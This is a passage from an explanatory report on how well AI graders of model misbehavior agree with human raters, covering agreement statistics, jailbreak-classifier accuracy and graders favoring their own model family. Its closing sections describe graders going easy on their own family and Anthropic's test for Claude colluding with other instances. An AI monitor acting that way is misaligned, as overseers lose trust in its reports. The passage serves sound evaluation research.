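Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The chance agreement, p_e, is how often both raters would agree if they gave verdicts at random but at their usual frequencies. In the second row, people flag 1% of transcripts and the grader flags 1.9%. By chance, they would both flag 0.01 × 0.019 of the transcripts and both pass 0.99 × 0.981, for a total p_e of 0.971. Kappa is then 0.62. For the grader that never flags anything, p_e is 0.99, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

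Kappa also depends on how common the misbehavior is. The last row shows the useful grader, with the same sensitivity and specificity, on a set in which half the transcripts are bad. Percent agreement falls to 94.5% while kappa rises to 0.89. On a widely used scale, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and one of 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", but the scale doesn't adjust for how common the misbehavior is.

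Percent agreement and kappa can give very different impressions of the same grader. For *MHSafeEval* (2026), a benchmark for safety in mental-health conversations, two experts judged 100 counseling dialogues from seven categories of harm. The grader agreed with them on 78% to 87% of the dialogues, depending on the comparison, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. By the kappa formula, chance alone would have produced agreement on somewhere between 64% and 80% of the dialogues.

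Spearman correlation suits graders that give scores instead of verdicts. It measures how similarly two raters order the transcripts. Suppose people score five transcripts 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9, and the grader scores them 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The orders are identical, so the correlation is 1. But with a threshold of 7, people flag one transcript and the grader flags two, so the measured rate is twice the true rate.

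### Bloom's 40 transcripts

To validate Bloom's grader, Gupta and colleagues hand-scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviors and had 11 models grade the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had the highest Spearman correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75. Most of the other models did acceptably, but gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini looked less suitable.

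The team then sorted the scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). Opus 4.1 and the human raters agreed most often at the two extremes. This is encouraging for a tool that counts scores of 7 and above, although that threshold borders the middle band, where agreement was lower. In a few cases, one scored a transcript low and the other scored it high. Gupta and colleagues found no systematic error in these cases and attributed them to jargon-heavy transcripts and different readings of borderline behavior.

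While building Bloom, the team repeatedly revised the grader's prompt to fix mistakes made by Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, the two best graders, and it acknowledges that this probably gave them an advantage. A model that replaces Opus 4.1 would use a prompt tailored to other models' mistakes, so it could agree with people less than its general ability would suggest.

A sample of 40 is large enough to show that both models' scores correlate with human ratings. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.1's correlation of 0.86 runs from about 0.72 to 0.93, and the interval for Sonnet 4.5's correlation of 0.75 runs from about 0.54 to 0.87. Opus 4.1's lead is less certain, though it is somewhat firmer than the overlapping intervals suggest because both models graded the same transcripts.

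The sample has only three or four transcripts per behavior, too few to show how well the grader handles any particular one. It is also too small to measure accurately how often the grader flags clean transcripts. If 20 of the 40 transcripts were clean and the grader flagged none of them, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean transcripts with no false alarms.

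Gupta and colleagues picked transcripts from across the range of scores, which makes good use of a small sample but tends to raise the correlation. In an ordinary suite, most transcripts may score between 1 and 3, and a one-point error affects their ranking much more than it would for transcripts scoring 2, 5 and 9.

The repeated-scoring test used a separate set of 50 transcripts. GPT-5's scores varied most for self-preservation and for reasoning unfaithfulness, in which a model's written reasoning misrepresents how it reached its answer. They also varied more on transcripts with higher average scores, which are the most likely to count as misbehavior. A rate based on only a few of them could therefore change noticeably from one run to the next.

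Agreement can also depend on how many rubric dimensions the grader scores at once. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) labeled 65 audit transcripts for evaluation awareness, meaning signs that the target model suspects a test. Petri's grader normally scores every dimension in one call. A version that scored one dimension per call matched the human labels better, so the team used it for evaluation awareness but kept the default version for the overall "concerning" score, which summarizes the other dimensions. All 65 transcripts came from a group already flagged for evaluation awareness, so the comparison provides little evidence about cases that graders miss.

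### Twenty-one graders on general tasks

The broadest comparison of graders with human labels covers answer quality, not misbehavior. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 graders from nine providers on three benchmarks of paired answers, collecting about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons with expert preferences, JudgeBench has 350 items in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. For models that normally reason before answering, they turned reasoning off or kept it short, so the results may understate what those models can do.

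On MT-Bench, percent agreement ranged from 79% to 85%, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. The gap between the two measures averaged 38.6 percentage points on MT-Bench, compared with about 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between percent agreement and kappa to chance agreement, but on MT-Bench chance explains only part of it. They put the chance rate at about one third, because a verdict can be A, B or a tie. At that rate, 85% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.77, well above the 0.48 they report for a typical grader with that much agreement. The rest of the gap probably comes from comparisons that people called a tie, which their percent agreement excludes and their kappa appears to include. Graders that recognize clear preferences seem to do much worse at recognizing when people saw no difference. Misbehavior studies can overstate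 a grader's agreement with people in the same way. *MHSafeEval*, for instance, excluded dialogues on which an expert gave a neutral verdict.

Whether newer models agree better with the labels depends on what the labels record.

| Grader | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Kappa, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.451 | 0.487 | 0.809 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
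| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.447 | 0.603 | 0.830 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.440 | 0.633 | 0.886 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.484 | 0.782 | 0.871 |

On JudgeBench, where the correct answer is a matter of fact, every newer model in the table did much better than its predecessor. On MT-Bench, where the labels record preferences, GPT-5.4 was hardly closer to the experts than GPT-4o, a model almost two years older, and GPT-5.4-mini did worse than GPT-4o-mini (0.376 versus 0.396). Misbehavior rubrics call for both kinds of judgment. Newer graders will probably get better at factual questions, such as whether a model lied about running a test, but they may be no closer to people than older graders on questions that are more like preferences, such as whether a reply was too flattering.

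Doing well on one benchmark was also a weak predictor of doing well on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 graders on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranked seventeenth on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. Some of these changes in rank mean little, because the MT-Bench kappas were so close together that tiny differences changed the order.

The study also shows why consistency is a poor substitute for a comparison with people. When graders judged the same MT-Bench pairs repeatedly, Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. Its verdicts were stable because it kept making the same mistake, which was to favor one position. The answer shown there won about 69% of the time, even though the team showed every pair in both orders.

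### Accuracy on jailbroken responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, tests graders on much harder material. It studies jailbreaks, attempts to get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Researchers measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of requests for which a grader flags a harmful answer.

The team used five attack methods to put 100 requests from HarmBench to four open-weight target models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. One method sends the unaltered request several times. GCG adds a computer-optimized string of characters to the request, and a variant called GCG-REINFORCE uses a grader's verdicts to guide the search for that string. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 copies of the request with random changes to the characters.

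People then rated 6,642 responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 and above counting as harmful. The researchers labeled 2,370 themselves and paid outside raters to label the rest. The researchers checked 90 of the outside raters' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

Four graders built for safety work (Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and HarmBench's own classifier) judged a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful. On average, they were only slightly more accurate than the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy varied with the target model. When the attacker asked directly, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Overall, responses from small models were slightly harder to judge. Accuracy also varied considerably with the method of attack, the type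 of harm and the individual request.

A different threshold would not have made the graders reliable. The paper reports the AUROC, which is the chance that a grader gives a randomly chosen harmful response a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. This measure does not depend on the threshold, and a value of 0.5 is no better than chance. For JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B's responses, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG.

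These figures come from a set of responses full of confusing cases, so they do not describe graders in ordinary use. To save money, the researchers asked people to label only the responses that another grader, StrongREJECT, had flagged. This removed most plain refusals, which almost any grader would get right. By the paper's counts, people judged 5,205 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmless, so more than three quarters of StrongREJECT's flags were false alarms. The four graders are also specialized classifiers, older and weaker than the general models that developers now use. Part of the disagreement may come from different rubrics, since the human raters counted partial compliance as harmful even when the instructions in the response would not have worked.

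The result about Best-of-N should hold for better graders too. An attack counts as successful if the grader flags any of its attempts, so each extra attempt is another chance of a false alarm. If a grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 1,000 harmless responses. In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterward.

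That correction multiplies the success rate by the grader's precision. It requires human labels for each attack and target model and does not account for harmful responses that the grader missed. The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request before concluding that an attack worked.

ReliableBench, a new dataset, keeps the 41 requests on which graders were most accurate. This raises average accuracy from the mid-fifties to 70%, but a benchmark of easily judged requests leaves out subtler harms. A second new dataset, JudgeStressTest, collects 971 responses on which at most one of the four graders was right, for testing future graders. The graders' mistakes overlapped heavily. One grader's accuracy fell to 17% on responses that the other three all got wrong. On some requests the graders were nearly unanimous and still disagreed with people, so agreement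 among graders cannot replace human labels.

### How well people agree with each other

A grader cannot match human raters perfectly if the raters disagree with each other. Most safety datasets have too few raters per item to show how much raters differ. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States to rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. After removing careless raters, they had 104 ratings of each conversation. A safety expert also labeled every conversation, and five other experts checked the labels.

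The expert label and the crowd's majority verdict differed on 34% of the conversations. In 30%, the expert saw a problem and the majority did not, and in 4% it was the other way round. A grader that matched every expert label would agree with the crowd only 66% of the time. The choice of raters also changes the rate of problems treated as true, which is 26 percentage points higher by the experts' labels than by the crowd's.

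Some of this disagreement is carelessness or chance, but much of it is systematic. *PluriHarms* (2026) collected 15,000 ratings of 150 prompts from 100 people, choosing prompts that were likely to divide them. Raters' education and past experience of toxic behavior, combined with the content of the prompt, helped explain which prompts each rater found harmful. Adding raters would average out random errors, but these differences would remain.

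A grader can still predict the average opinion of a group better than most of its members do. *Annotation alignment* (2024) compared GPT-4 with 112 of the original raters on the 350 DICES conversations. GPT-4's verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the share of people who found each conversation unsafe, compared with 0.51 for the median rater, and GPT-4 did better than about 80% of individuals. Averaging over 112 people cancels out personal quirks, so the average is easier for a grader to match than one person's verdicts.

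GPT-4 disagreed with the majority of human raters on 48 conversations. It rated 27 of them safe when most people found them unsafe, and in 17 of those the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal matter. It rated the other 21 unsafe when most people found them safe, and in 15 of those the chatbot had either made a biased remark that people did not mind or failed to object to a hateful one. The two groups almost cancel out, so the share of conversations GPT-4 rated unsafe was within two percentage points of the majority's. The same grader would probably report too low a rate for a target model that gives a lot of personal advice and rarely discusses social groups.

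Several papers on misbehavior report how closely people agree with each other and with the grader. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), two people labeled 120 items. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people checked responses against a rubric of undesirable behavior. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), human raters looked for 23 kinds of deceptive act in the logs of a game between AI agents. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compares how three people and two graders rated the severity of unsafe reasoning, and *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) compares GPT-4o's judgments with the majority judgment of three people on 300 responses.

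| Source | Behavior | People with each other | Grader with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* | Reward hacking | 93% (κ = 0.85) | 88% (κ = 0.76) |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Rubric violations | 88.9% (κ = 0.76) | 86.7% (κ = 0.71) |
| *Lies We Can See* | Deception in a game | κ = 0.79 | κ = 0.71 |
| *Chain of Risk* | Unsafe reasoning, scored 1 to 5 | 80.9% | 84.7% |
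| *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* | Sycophancy | 75.2% | 81.5% (κ = 0.63) |

In each case, the grader agrees with people almost as well as people agree with each other, or better. The sycophancy comparison favors the grader, because it compares the grader with a majority verdict but compares people with one another individually. Even so, on many samples of this kind, graders evidently agree with people nearly as much as human disagreement allows, so a better grader could not raise the agreement figure much.

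A grader that reaches the ceiling can still give an inaccurate rate. Disagreements between two people may roughly cancel out if each is stricter about half the time, but a grader may lean consistently in one direction. In one category of the reward-hacking study, the two people each flagged 11 of 15 items (73%) and the grader flagged 8 (53%). The sample is tiny, but the difference is not visible in the overall agreement of 88%. In two other categories, the human raters agreed so little with each other (kappas of 0.33 and 0.44) that it is hard to tell a grader's mistake from an ambiguous item.

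### What an agreement figure covers

An agreement figure supports only the claim that one grader, with one rubric, sorted one population of transcripts about as people would. The result may not hold when the population changes. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports a high F1 score, 0.92, for its deception monitor, measured against the majority verdict of human raters. F1 combines precision and sensitivity. The same results imply a specificity of 0.886, and about two thirds of the items in the comparison were deceptive. If the target model deceived people in 1% of responses, a monitor with these error rates would report about 12%, and more than nine in ten of its flags would be false.

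The monitor's high F1 score would not apply to a different grader either. On a sample of 600 responses, the monitor agreed with Claude Sonnet 5 on 81.7%, with GPT-5.6 Luna on 80.2% and with Gemini 3.8 Flash on 69.5%. Replacing the monitor with one of these models would therefore change the label on between 18% and 31% of the responses, depending on the model.

Rewording the rubric can have a similar effect. Zhang's twelve prompts gave some target models very different harmful rates on the same responses, so close agreement with people under one prompt would not have implied close agreement under the others.

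Agreement varies by subject, even when the grader and rubric stay the same. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), graders agreed with human safety raters 62% to 71% of the time overall. Every grader was below 60% on questions about self-harm, while the best grader reached 78% on the easiest category. If a target model has more conversations about self-harm, its measured rate of misbehavior would therefore be less reliable than the overall agreement figures suggest.

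*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a more careful way to approve a grader. Two people labeled 60 items without seeing the graders' verdicts. The researchers used 30 of the items to develop the grading prompt, and the other 30 were labeled only after the prompt was final. To pass, a grader needed a kappa of at least 0.70 on both sets, and people could reject at most 15% of the cases it labeled as lies. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed. GPT-5.1 had a kappa of 0.80 on the first set and 0.83 on the second, so there was no sign that the prompt worked only on the items used to develop it.

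The limit on rejected labels sets a minimum precision, and precision falls as misbehavior becomes rarer. A grader that passes on a sample with many lies could therefore fail on one with few. A new release of the target model can change how often and in what ways it lies, so the grader would need to be approved again with fresh human labels even if the grader itself stayed the same.

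## Whether graders favor models of their own family

Developers often use their own models to grade their own models. In Bloom's benchmarks, for example, Claude Opus 4.1 scored other Claude models as well as competitors. Such a grader may have an *own-family preference*, meaning that it scores its own outputs, or those of other models from the same developer, too favorably. Its sensitivity and specificity would then differ between models in its own family and other models, which can change their ranking.

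It is hard to tell whether a grader rates models of its own family better than they deserve. If a Claude grader flags 2% of Claude's transcripts and 4% of GPT's, the grader may be lenient toward Claude, or Claude may behave better.

Even when a grader wrongly prefers its own answer, authorship may not be the reason. For example, a model that gets a math problem wrong will probably choose its own answer over a correct one, because the misunderstanding that produced the answer also makes it look right. The model might choose the same wrong answer no matter who had written it.

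### Self-recognition and familiar text

The claim that graders favor their own output became prominent in 2024. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng had language models compare summaries of news articles, and found that a model's preference for its own summaries correlated with its ability to recognize them. Some researchers took such results as a sign of situational awareness, meaning that a model knows something about what it is and uses that knowledge.

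Koki Wataoka and colleagues pointed to a cause of favoritism that doesn't require a grader to recognize who wrote a text. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that graders gave higher ratings than people did to text with low perplexity, meaning text that a model can easily predict. A model's own writing tends to be easy for it to predict, and the writing of a sibling with similar training probably is too. If this familiarity is the cause, a grader could favor its whole family.

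### Wrong votes for oneself and for others

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that many of the early results confuse self-preference with poor grading. Their test uses only questions on which the grader, when it answered them itself, did worse than a reference model. The grader compares its own bad answer with the reference answer, and the researchers record the probability it gives to a vote for itself. They then swap in a bad answer that another model gave to the same question and record the probability again. If s is the probability of a vote for the bad answer, the bias on that question is

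Δs = s(own bad answer) − s(another model's bad answer)

A grader that merely misunderstands the question should be about as likely to vote for either bad answer, so Δs should average roughly zero.

The team repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 comparisons. Only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant, and only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. Llama 3.2 3B had put an average probability of 30.6% on its own wrong answers to math problems, but it put about five points more on other models' wrong answers. The reversal was larger in the news-summary test from 2024, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were 18 to 23 percentage points more likely to vote for another model's inferior summary than for an inferior one of their own. This result depends on GPT-5's judgment of which summaries were inferior.

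The other findings are stronger evidence that graders favor their own answers. Llama 3.3 70B favored its own wrong answers by 23 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and Gemma 2 9B favored its own inferior answers by 23 points on a test of instruction following. Every grader tested on translation and truthfulness also showed a significant bias. Larger models tended to be more biased than smaller ones, as earlier studies had found. Asking graders to reason step by step before voting reduced the bias in some cases and increased it in others.

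The control measures how much a grader favors itself over other models. If some of those models belong to the grader's own family, a preference for the whole family partly cancels out, so Δs can be small even if the grader has that preference.

Another way to control for quality is to pair answers that are about equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 20 models on a ten-point scale, then paired answers whose scores differed by at most 0.25. They measured how often a grader chose its own answer from such pairs and subtracted a baseline measured on pairs that didn't include its answers. Strong models were often no less biased than weak ones, and some were more biased. Having graders compare answers on separate dimensions, instead of overall, reduced the bias by 31.5%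 on average.

Both findings depend on the scores that two models gave, which were used to match answers of equal quality. Three experts also grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, in a sample deliberately chosen to include many close calls. Their groupings agreed with the automatic pairing on 79.8% of pairs.

### A preference for relatives

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether graders favor models of their own family, without letting any grader judge its own answers. The models came from four open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a grader from each family compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

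The obvious way to look for bias is to check whether the Qwen grader prefers Qwen's answers to other families' answers. It does, by 16 percentage points, but Qwen's answers were also the strongest in the view of the panel as a whole. Awuni and colleagues therefore keep the answers fixed and change the grader. They write the average support that a grader from family j gives to answers from family c as

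P(j, c) = μ + a_j + b_c + γ_jc

where μ is the overall average, a_j is the effect of the grader, b_c is the general strength of the answers, and γ_jc is any special affinity between the two. Comparing Qwen's answers with other answers under the Qwen grader gives 4/3 × (b + γ), which mixes strength with affinity. Comparing the Qwen grader with other graders on Qwen's answers gives 4/3 × γ, and the strength of the answers drops out. (The factor 4/3 appears because each comparison sets one family against the average of the other three.)

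The table shows the results of both methods for the four families. Support is the share of comparisons that a family's answers win, with ties counting as half a win. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Family | Support from its own family's grader | Support from the other three graders | Same answers, different graders | Same grader, different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 6 |
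| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | 0 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 6 |

With the answers held fixed, Qwen and Yi have the same preference for their own families, although the last column makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look fair. The average preference across the four families is 6.7 points. Controls for answer length, similarity of style and estimated quality made little difference. A control for human verdicts on 248 of the comparisons also made little difference, but those verdicts are a noisy check because the two annotators agreed on only 66.5% of the items they labeled. The size of the effect depends on which graders are included, and the average falls to 3.7 points without the Qwen grader.

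Familiarity with the text statistically accounts for much of the graders' preference for their own family. On average, graders assigned about twice as much probability to each token of their own family's answers as to each token of other families' answers. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated effect of shared family by 61%, and the remaining effect was still significant. Awuni and colleagues don't conclude that familiarity causes the preference, because some other property could make a text both predictable and appealing to the same grader.

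The 6.7-point family preference may be an underestimate for this panel, because graders picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the two answers swapped places. The analysis counts those cases as ties, which removes the effect of position but also hides any family preference in them. Among consistent verdicts alone, the preference was 21.1 points, but that subset gives much more weight to the Qwen grader, so 21.1 isn't a corrected estimate.

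Ansari and colleagues found the same kind of preference in much newer models. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions that practicing physicians had asked. All eight models then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written each one. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven. This controls for the answer's quality, because all eight models ranked the same answer.

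Every model ranked its own answers too high by this measure, by an average of 1.22 positions in a list of eight. The bias ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol and did not follow the quality of the answers. Claude Opus 5 wrote the best answers in the panel's view, and its bias of 0.97 was in the middle of the range. Qwen3.8 27B would have looked unbiased in a simple count of wins, because its answers were so weak that even when it ranked them too high, it preferred them to a competitor's only 18.8% of the time. In another test with simulated consultations, the average bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, depending on the length of the conversation.

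Models also ranked their family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than models from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it can't show by itself that models favor their siblings. Combined with the 1.22 average for models' own answers, however, it suggests that they do. If models favored only themselves, the family average would be about 0.61, because half of its rankings would show no preference. The two published averages together imply that models ranked a sibling's answer about 1.2 positions higher than outsiders did, and their own answer about 1.4 positions higher. This calculation assumes that the family average weights every ranking equally, and it cannot show whether all four families behave this way.

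Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so a model's higher ranking of its own answer may sometimes reflect a clinical merit that the other models did not detect. The rankings also don't reliably predict how a model would grade its own answers against a fixed threshold. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 positions higher than the other models did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5. This can happen when a grader favors its own answers but scores all answers strictly.

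### Pass/fail criteria

Grading misbehavior means checking one transcript against a rubric, which is a different task from picking a favorite among several answers. The closest study is *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), in which graders read one response at a time and decide whether it meets a criterion. Twelve models from five families both wrote and graded the responses.

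The measure starts from criteria that a response truly fails. The overestimation rate, O(J, G), is the share of model G's failures that grader J wrongly marks as passes. A high rate for a grader's own failures may mean only that it misses failures in general, so Pombal and colleagues divide by its average rate for models from other families:

overestimation ratio = O(J, J) / (average of O(J, G) over unrelated models G)

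A ratio of 1 means that the grader is as likely to excuse a failure by a model outside its family as one of its own. At 1.5, it is 50% more likely to excuse its own. The family version of the ratio puts the other models in the grader's family in the numerator and leaves out the grader itself, so it measures favoritism toward the family separately from favoritism toward itself.

If the criterion is that a model behaved acceptably, a failure wrongly marked as a pass is a missed case of misbehavior, so the overestimation rate is one minus the sensitivity. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 on unrelated models misses 10% of their bad transcripts. If its overestimation rate were 1.5 times as high for models of its own family, it would miss 15% of their bad transcripts, for a sensitivity of 0.85.

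The researchers used three benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. They took 177 problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and asked graders whether each response would pass each of the problem's tests, 5,685 tests in all. HealthBench contains 5,000 medical conversations and more than 48,000 criteria, many of them subjective. No program can check those, so the researchers used a majority vote of five large models, one from each family, as a substitute for verified answers.

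The table gives the ratios for some of the larger graders. In each cell, the first number is for the grader's own responses and the second is for responses from other models in its family.

| Grader | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 / 1.16 | 20.15 / 11.91 | 1.54 / 1.37 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.30 / 1.50 | 5.97 / 8.95 | 1.00 / 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 / 1.10 | 1.78 / 1.62 | 0.93 / 0.89 |
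| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 / 1.07 | 1.71 / 1.70 | 0.90 / 0.91 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 / 1.18 | 0.83 / 1.18 | 1.12 / 1.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 / 1.11 | 1.34 / 1.20 | 0.71 / 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 / 1.03 | 1.03 / 1.04 | 1.10 / 1.10 |

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve graders had a ratio above 1 for their own responses, but for most of them the excess was within the margin of error. GPT-5's ratio, for example, was 1.47, with a margin of error from 0.48 to 2.53.

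The LiveCodeBench results are much clearer. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as that of an unrelated model, and 12 times as likely to pass failing code from gpt-oss-120b, its only relative in the study. That model, in turn, was more lenient toward GPT-5 than toward itself. Such large ratios are possible partly because GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly and seldom passed other models' failing code, which makes the denominator small. A ratio of 20 could mean 20% against 1% or 2% against 0.1%.

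Better models may also make subtler mistakes that any grader would find harder to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues sorted the LiveCodeBench responses by how often all twelve graders misjudged them and recalculated the ratio among responses of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups and about 7 in the next. The ratio for gpt-oss-120b fell to 1.13 in the hardest group, so difficulty may explain most of its apparent bias there. On HealthBench criteria that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 was 1.46 times as likely to wrongly pass its own response as Claude's.

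The bias also affected final scores on HealthBench. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points out of 100 more than its general leniency would predict, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 points more. The two Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves or for each other. The figures for the GPT models are probably too low, because the vote that defined the correct grades included a model from their own family. Without that model's vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to about 1.67.

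Some HealthBench criteria describe faults, and a response loses points for meeting them. Graders favored themselves more on these negative criteria than on positive ones. Misbehavior rubrics consist almost entirely of negative criteria, such as deceiving the user or hiding an error, so the bias may affect them more than HealthBench's overall figures suggest. Subject matter had an even larger effect. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy, and comparatively weak on instruction following, which is easier to verify. Judging whether a reply was too flattering therefore probably leaves more room for bias than judging whether the model deleted a file.

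On IFEval, graders showed much more self-preference when they chose between two responses than when they applied pass/fail criteria or gave one response an overall score. Results from rankings and head-to-head comparisons, including those for the medical questions, may therefore overstate the bias in misbehavior scores.

More reasoning did not reduce self-preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 0.98 on IFEval at its default setting. At low, medium and high reasoning effort, its ratio was between 1.55 and 1.63, while its accuracy rose from 84% to about 92%. A grader can become more accurate overall while its remaining errors become more biased toward its own outputs.

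The study provides some evidence that self-recognition is a cause. When the nine open-weight graders guessed which LiveCodeBench responses were their own, their ratio was 1.88 for those they recognized and 0.72 for those they did not. Predictability explained less than Awuni and colleagues found. Among the quarter of responses that graders found most predictable, the ratio on LiveCodeBench was still 1.48. Neither comparison shows the effect of changing a text's style without changing its quality.

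### Committees of graders

In a committee with one member from each family, a biased grader has only one vote. Pombal and colleagues tested a majority vote of five graders. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 alone was 20.2 times as likely to excuse a failure by GPT-5 as one by an unrelated model, and the committee was 4.2 times as likely. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses, the ratio fell from 1.78 to 1.29. The committee still favored GPT-5 partly because its members made some of the same mistakes. On IFEval, the reductions were too small to distinguish from chance.

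The paper attributes the improvement mainly to having accurate graders on the committee, and partly to having graders from different families. Its evidence is a regression on 2,497 possible committees, which does not really test the claim. The regression predicts the average of the members' individual ratios instead of the ratio for their joint vote, and it associates more accurate members with more self-preference.

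Dropping the criteria on which graders disagree most also lowered the bias on IFEval. In misbehavior grading, this could remove the criteria that cover subtle deception, because graders may disagree most about those.

The makeup of a panel can also favor some target models over others. If a panel has one grader each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each of those developers has a grader that may favor its models, but Meta and Alibaba have no grader of their own. Excluding graders from the target model's family would avoid this, but then each developer's models would be graded by a different panel. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, a panel in which one grader came from the same family as one of the models being compared reached a different verdict from a family-balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

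### Telling the grader who wrote the transcript

Anthropic tests whether Claude is more lenient toward unacceptable behavior, such as misleading output or unauthorized actions, when told that another instance of Claude was responsible. Claude scores the same transcript under two attributions, one to another instance of Claude and one to a different frontier model, so the transcript's quality can't explain a difference in scores. Anthropic is concerned about collusion, in which Claude would go easy on similar models when it is supposed to be checking them.

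Anthropic observed this bias in Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is the first model since then to show it clearly, scoring 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when the label named Claude. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the earlier system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes measurable favoritism in Claude Haiku 4.5 and only a marginal bias, below 0.2 points, in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A bias of 0.1 points is small, but it can still be clear in the sense that chance is unlikely to explain it.

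An average this small can still hide a larger effect at the threshold. If the 0.1 came from the grader scoring one bad transcript in ten a full point lower, and those transcripts would otherwise have just reached the threshold, the grader's sensitivity would fall by ten percentage points. The measured rate would still barely change if misbehavior were rare.

More seriously, the test can detect only a reaction to the label. Suppose a grader's score is the sum of the score the behavior deserves, an adjustment t for the familiarity of the text, and an adjustment l for the stated author. Scoring the same transcript under two labels leaves the deserved score and t unchanged, so when Anthropic subtracts one score from the other, only the difference in l remains. A grader could therefore be very lenient toward anything written in Claude's style and still show no bias on this test.

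The medical study suggests that the part of self-preference that doesn't depend on author labels can be larger than the part that does. Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking on 200 of the questions with every answer's author named. Average self-preference was 1.24 positions without the names and 1.15 with them, so the labels slightly reduced the bias. A test that measured only the effect of labels would have shown a small bias against the graders' own models and missed a preference of more than one position in their favor.

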